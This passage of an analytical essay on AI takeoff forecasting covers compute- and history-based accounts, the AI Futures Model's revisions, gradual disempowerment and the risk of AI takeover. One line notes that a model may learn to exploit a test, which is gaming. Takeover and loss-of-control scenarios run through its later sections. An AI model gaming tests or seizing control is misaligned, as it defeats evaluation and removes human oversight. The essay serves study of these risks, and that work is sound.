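Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's chart of task lengths. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. An earlier study attributes 46 per cent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute. On those figures, software progress alone would cut the human share of research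 by about 69 per cent a year. The central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, far above the level needed for an explosion.

None of these inputs is known precisely, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of draws.

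Tadepalli does not regard 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since the historical data are too noisy and may not describe AI research today. The finding that efficiency is probably the weaker margin is more robust. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

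The model covers the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute for training and experiments, so acceleration could stall for the reasons Davidson gives even in a draw where both returns exceed 1. It also assumes that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real research is less orderly, and some of the sceptics' strongest evidence comes from that disorder.

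### Real work and deployment

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, wrote an essay titled *Where's the intelligence explosion?* Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. His measure was the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from capability scores and METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening.

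A gap of this size would greatly affect how much AI research AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, cutting the task length 33-fold multiplies the share of work that needs people by nearly 100. If the forecasts implied that people were still essential for 0.5 per cent of research, the figure based on the internal data would be about 49 per cent. The higher figure seems closer to METR's finding that AI was not yet making major contributions to model training on its own.

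A constant 33-fold gap would delay automation by about 20 months, or five doublings at one every four months, but wouldn't prevent it. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into task lengths rather than from METR's measurements. Naam's point about growth is therefore a stronger objection than his point about length. For capability to become the weaker margin in Tadepalli's central case, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete would have to double about every 14 months instead of every four. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend that slow, but a few more such periods could.

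Naam and METR may both be right. METR's estimate covers well-specified, easy-to-score tasks, while Naam looks at the messier work people give to AI. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the economy. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient, and so speed up its own development, without becoming nearly as good at running a business. But this acceleration would stall if research needed more of the broad abilities, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

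Tom Reed objects that much of the data AI still needs for those broad abilities comes only from deployment, as developers find failures in real use and repair them one at a time. Faster researchers and better algorithms wouldn't supply this data. If a serious failure happens once in 100,000 jobs, a company that handles 1,000 jobs a day will see it about once every 100 days. Simulating the work helps only if someone already knows roughly what can go wrong.

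This fits the history-based account better than an ordinary compute bottleneck does, because what a system can learn next depends on what it has already encountered in the world. One reply is that wider deployment finds rare failures sooner. At a million jobs a day, the same failure would appear about ten times daily. Another is that better algorithms can learn more from each example. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has had this effect, which would make a shortage of data less of an obstacle.

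AI research also generates some of its own deployment data. When a model writes faulty code or misreads an experiment at Anthropic, its users are also the people who train the next model, and they can often see the failure within hours. Reed's bottleneck should therefore slow AI's spread into other work more than it slows the research loop. It would still affect research where mistakes take a long time to appear, such as when a design choice that works in small models fails months later in a large one.

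## How each account shapes forecasts and takeoff scenarios

The compute-based account can produce dates because forecasters already measure and project effective compute. They estimate how much a milestone requires, then find the year in which projected growth reaches that amount. Davidson's three-year forecast from 2023 came from a model of this kind, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Closing that gap in three years requires average growth of about 21-fold a year. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues calculated for the past decade, it would take four years.

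The requirement is harder to estimate than the growth. Early forecasters based their estimates on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 estimate, based on the compute it would take to train something like a human brain, had a median of 2050. Newer forecasts mostly extrapolate from what AI systems can already do.

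### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known dated scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025 but automate all its coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. It has one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median when more than half of the probability is spread over later years.

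Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since replaced the calculations behind that scenario. Their AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, tracks two skills, coding (the ability to carry out experiments) and research taste (the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results). At each step of a simulation, these skills and the compute available for experiments determine how fast software improves. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves both skills before the next step.

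The group uses these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work |
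| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The original model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in task lengths until it reaches a length the forecaster thinks would be enough. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, help from AI, and the possibility that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. Progress from there to a superhuman researcher depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is by then and how fast it improves. The date for top-expert-dominating AI is less reliable because the model converts research skill to general ability very roughly.

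Research taste also largely determines how fast the takeoff is. With the model's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research would take about 20 per cent longer than the last. In the older calculations for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes two months, an infinite series of doublings would finish in under seven months on the older assumption, while ten doublings would take more than four years on the newer one.

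The doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. Takeoff can be quick even in the rest, because compute and coding also improve. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, estimated a 30 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance in under three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

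### How the forecast reached 2027

At first, the new model's median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, was about five years later than the older model's. About two of those years came from assuming less help from AI before it could automate coding completely. The older model had neglected diminishing returns to software research and also contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, accounting for the compute that experiments need, and changes to various settings each added about a year. New evidence about AI affected the forecast less than these corrections did.

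During 2026 the forecasts moved back. The table shows median dates for the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to new measurements of task length. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long task length takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the task length that an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This second change reflected a new judgement about the capability required rather than a measurement of AI progress. On a simple exponential trend with four-month doublings, it alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

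In August the group added a method that doesn't depend on task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from how much AI speeds up software engineers, which they call coding uplift. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, the uplift is 2 and the gain is 1. They assumed that the gain grows exponentially, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20:

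months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂(19 / present gain)

Kokotajlo set the present uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The next table shows how much the date depends on these inputs.

| Present coding uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
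| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4. The 1.04 figure was the low end of a METR study, and METR thought the study had underestimated the benefit because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The date therefore moves by more than two and a half years depending on which measurement of current uplift a forecaster believes.

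The August revision also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because in the revised model better algorithms help only after a new system has been trained. The group's views had otherwise barely changed. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

Less than three months later, METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed those views considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating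 AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

These figures came from several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI had automated gave late 2027. Keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November gave the full model a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the median later.

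Most of these methods give 2027, but they aren't independent. Several rely on METR's very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace. Keeping only the simulations that match what happened is a sound way to learn from a surprise if the model includes the surprise's true cause. But if part of the speedup came from Anthropic's late start on reinforcement learning, the method would count a one-off gain as evidence of a strong feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their earlier model was wrong and could not settle on one.

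Other forecasters have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under half. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50 per cent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts that chance at about 20 per cent, and his median for full automation is 2040.

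The dates also depend on choices that no trend can predict. Lifland wants developers to pause, and argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use such forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. The forecast's median moved by about two years between January and August, which supports their advice.

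### If judgement improves more slowly

The November forecast assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving quickly, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly tests part of that skill. It gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. A model that matched the best human expert's score with half the experimental compute counted as having twice the expert's taste. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert's taste, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37.

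By that measure, the taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores showed no change in trend. Both results can hold because matching even a slightly better score by running extra experiments can take a lot of compute. So even here, whether progress has accelerated depends on the measure.

TasteVal gave the models their research problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose worthwhile ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested this in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to find better questions. Political science differs from AI research, but Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to design new AI tests.

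ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the AI Futures Model around this distinction. Researchers first find an improvement in small experiments. Some share of the gain survives at full scale, which ronbodkin calls transfer. Some share of the gain measured at full scale is then of real value to users or to science, which he calls validity. A higher test score has low validity if, for example, the model has learned to exploit the test.

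The real gain depends on both transfer and validity, because the two multiply. If a small experiment indicates a gain of 10 points, but only 80 per cent of it transfers and only half of that is valid, the real gain is 4 points. Perfect transfer would raise it only to 5. To gain more than that from the same experiment, researchers would have to become better at judging what is worth measuring.

AI can practise predicting transfer because a full-scale run shows whether the prediction was right. Judging validity is harder to practise because feedback may come late or not at all. So in the main version of ronbodkin's model, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgement about transfer by 3 standard deviations of human research skill, and its judgement about validity by 0.5. Going from the median researcher to the top one in a thousand takes about 3.1 standard deviations, which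 is about one year of progress at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

In the model, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if validity improves at the same rate as transfer, and in February 2029 if validity improves slowly. This assumption about judgement therefore delays the milestone by 20 months. The delay is much shorter than five years because AI speeds up research in the model, so each calendar year contains more than one year of progress at the 2025 pace.

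The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and the evidence for 3 isn't conclusive either. The AI Futures Project based its estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. These cover only skills that someone has found a way to measure, so they are a better guide to transfer than to validity. But even in the pessimistic version, AI overtakes top experts within about two and a quarter years of ronbodkin's post.

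### What the history-based account would track

Slow validity is easy to explain on the history-based account, since good judgement about what matters may come only from experience. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, on real tasks, and that this is what limits the speed of progress. In the same discussion, Cotra asks whether AI could instead apply what it learned in fields where data are easy to collect. If it could, more training in those fields would speed up progress.

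A forecaster who takes this account seriously needs to track, among other things besides compute, the commitments that developers have already made in training. These include the order of the training stages, the data and the tests they rewarded the model for passing. On this account, such commitments help determine what the model can become.

The time it takes to reverse a commitment would also help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a model trained for 100 days and developed an unwanted behaviour on day 70. Going back to a copy from that day means repeating 30 days of training. If the cause was in the data from the beginning, the developer has to repeat all 100 days and also find better data. Training that is four times as efficient cuts the 30 days to 7.5 and the 100 to 25, but it doesn't speed up collecting the data. Evidence that retraining is getting faster would therefore favour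 the compute-based account, while longer waits for new experience would favour the history-based one.

The forecaster would also count lost options, meaning abilities that a new system could acquire but the existing one no longer can at an acceptable cost. Developers could measure this by regularly training a long-trained model and a fresh one on the same new tasks. Dohare and colleagues ran a small-scale version of this test, and their network fell behind a newly trained one after about 40 image categories. Researchers would need a series of such results for leading models, along with the cost of the best available remedy each time.

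The history-based account has not yet produced a dated forecast. That would require knowing how fast commitments accumulate, how much each one limits later learning, and how quickly developers are getting better at undoing them. Okanohara's equations don't provide these numbers. The account does support conditional predictions, for example that a model in continuous training for years will fall behind a new one of the same size unless its developers restore its plasticity. Researchers could test that, but the result wouldn't show when superintelligence will arrive.

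The history-based account gives no dates, so it is harder to use and to refute than *AI 2027*, whose timeline can be checked against actual progress and adjusted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to 75 per cent. The scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the lower pace, and from about August 2027 to late 2028 at the higher one.

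Some compute-based forecasters take learning problems seriously. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo names continual learning and the amount of data AI needs as the two most plausible limits on present methods. But he thinks AI could automate most AI research without overcoming either, by working from very large stores of notes, retraining often and learning from all its deployed copies at once. That research might then find better ways for AI to learn. On his view, weak learning delays takeoff only if it prevents AI from automating research.

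### Changes that society can't undo

Whether learning can be reversed is a separate question from whether social change can be. A developer can restore an old copy of a model in minutes, but a government that has spent ten years replacing its officials with AI can't quickly recover what those officials knew. A network may also lose its ability to learn without any loss of human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control through a long series of small changes, without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less influence through wages, strikes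 and eventually votes.

Losses in one area also make losses in another more likely. Companies that earn most of their income with few employees can spend it on influencing politics, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to restrain them. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income and their share falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. After 20 years they receive about 21.5 per cent, without a sharp drop in any single year. By then, people who want to reverse the change have less money and bargaining power.

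The argument that people would lose influence is plausible, but it is less certain that the loss would be permanent. While voters still had power, they could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, or require human officials to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between companies and between states would discourage this, because whoever kept people in charge might fall behind. That depends on how large the disadvantage is. They also give no threshold at which the loss of influence becomes irreversible.

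The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and the erosion of economic and political institutions. These harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

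The collapse can be sudden even if everything leading to it was gradual. Suppose a shock becomes a catastrophe only if five independent safeguards all fail. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, one shock in 100,000 causes a catastrophe. If slow damage raises each failure rate to 50 per cent, one in 32 does. A fivefold rise in each failure rate makes a catastrophe more than 3,000 times as likely, so someone who watched only one safeguard would underestimate the danger.

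In both cases, the important date for people trying to respond may be the point of no return, which Mowshowitz defines as the time when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He distinguishes it from the moment when AI takes over AI research and from the moment when AI is visibly in charge, which could come much later. He thinks it's realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass this point in 2027, and he expects the loss of control to be gradual, though it's useful to speak of a single point.

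Such a point is difficult to observe because it depends on what people could still do rather than on what has happened. The theft of a model's weights is a smaller example. A rival can continue development with the stolen copy, so the company can no longer stop development by itself if a model starts behaving dangerously. The theft doesn't change the model's capabilities, so a capabilities index would not change either. Forethought lists windows of opportunity that close early as one reason not to leave every problem to a future superintelligence.

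### Institutions as a brake

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will weaken institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on how institutions slow AI's effects. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming such obstacles. They also want serious institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

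Their position builds on an argument from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the comparison useful unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement invalidates it. He thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

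The two sides interpret Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks very differently. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated it to a superhuman researcher in late 2027. In a note on the chart, Narayanan objects that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process that connects them, and that even automating the process might not speed up progress. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. Delivery has become only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

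Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. That would slow change and let people keep control. He admits that fully automated self-improvement could remove this safeguard, and he considers such automation a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

His software example is good evidence about how quickly organisations change today, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the work between the tasks. The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues depends on whether companies that keep people in important roles can compete with those that don't. If they can, slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt; otherwise, it only means that people lose their influence over a longer period.

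### Fast or slow, smooth or stepwise

Pace and shape can combine in four ways. In the table, a "fast" takeoff lasts a few years at most, and a "stepwise" one includes advances far above the earlier trend.

| Combination | What people would see | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and smooth | Each system is somewhat better than the last, but new ones arrive in quick succession | The AI Futures Project; Christiano, as a serious possibility |
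| Fast and stepwise | Little warning, then one system moves far ahead | Yudkowsky |
| Slow and smooth | AI spreads through the economy over decades | Hanson; Kapoor and colleagues, for society |
| Slow and stepwise | Long plateaus with occasional leaps | No prominent forecaster |

The entry for Kapoor and colleagues describes the transformation of society, since AI could improve quickly while organisations adopted it slowly. Hanson's expectation also covers capability, because he thought progress would come from thousands of small insights.

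The slow, stepwise combination has no prominent advocate, but it would fit the history-based account quite well. A system might approach a ceiling set by its early training and stay there until developers found a better way to train its successor. Truong and Truong saw ceilings rise in steps on their puzzles, though they did not forecast a takeoff from this. In a slow, stepwise takeoff, people would have more time than in a fast, smooth one, but less idea when the next leap was coming. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk has the same shape, with slow damage followed by sudden collapse, but it concerns society rather than machine ability.

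Under Christiano's recent forecast, even a gradual takeoff could be fast and dangerous. He is the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and considerably higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

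He was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he wants companies to immediately pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology in the middle of an intelligence explosion, leaving American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their models becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

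None of this contradicts Christiano's 2018 argument that slightly weaker systems would have large effects before the strongest ones arrived. He did not argue that the whole process would take decades. AI that already speeds up its own development is the kind of precursor he expected. In a feedback loop, each new system can be only moderately better than the last while the time between systems shrinks from a year to a few months.

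Yet his own economic test might still classify the result as a fast takeoff. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and world output doubles during 2029. A slow takeoff would require output to double over a four-year period before that. At 3 per cent growth, it would rise by only about 13 per cent between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. The takeoff would count as slow only if the economy took much longer to respond, with several years of very rapid growth before the first one-year doubling. Machine ability could therefore rise without a sudden jump and still leave the economy and policymakers almost no time to adjust.
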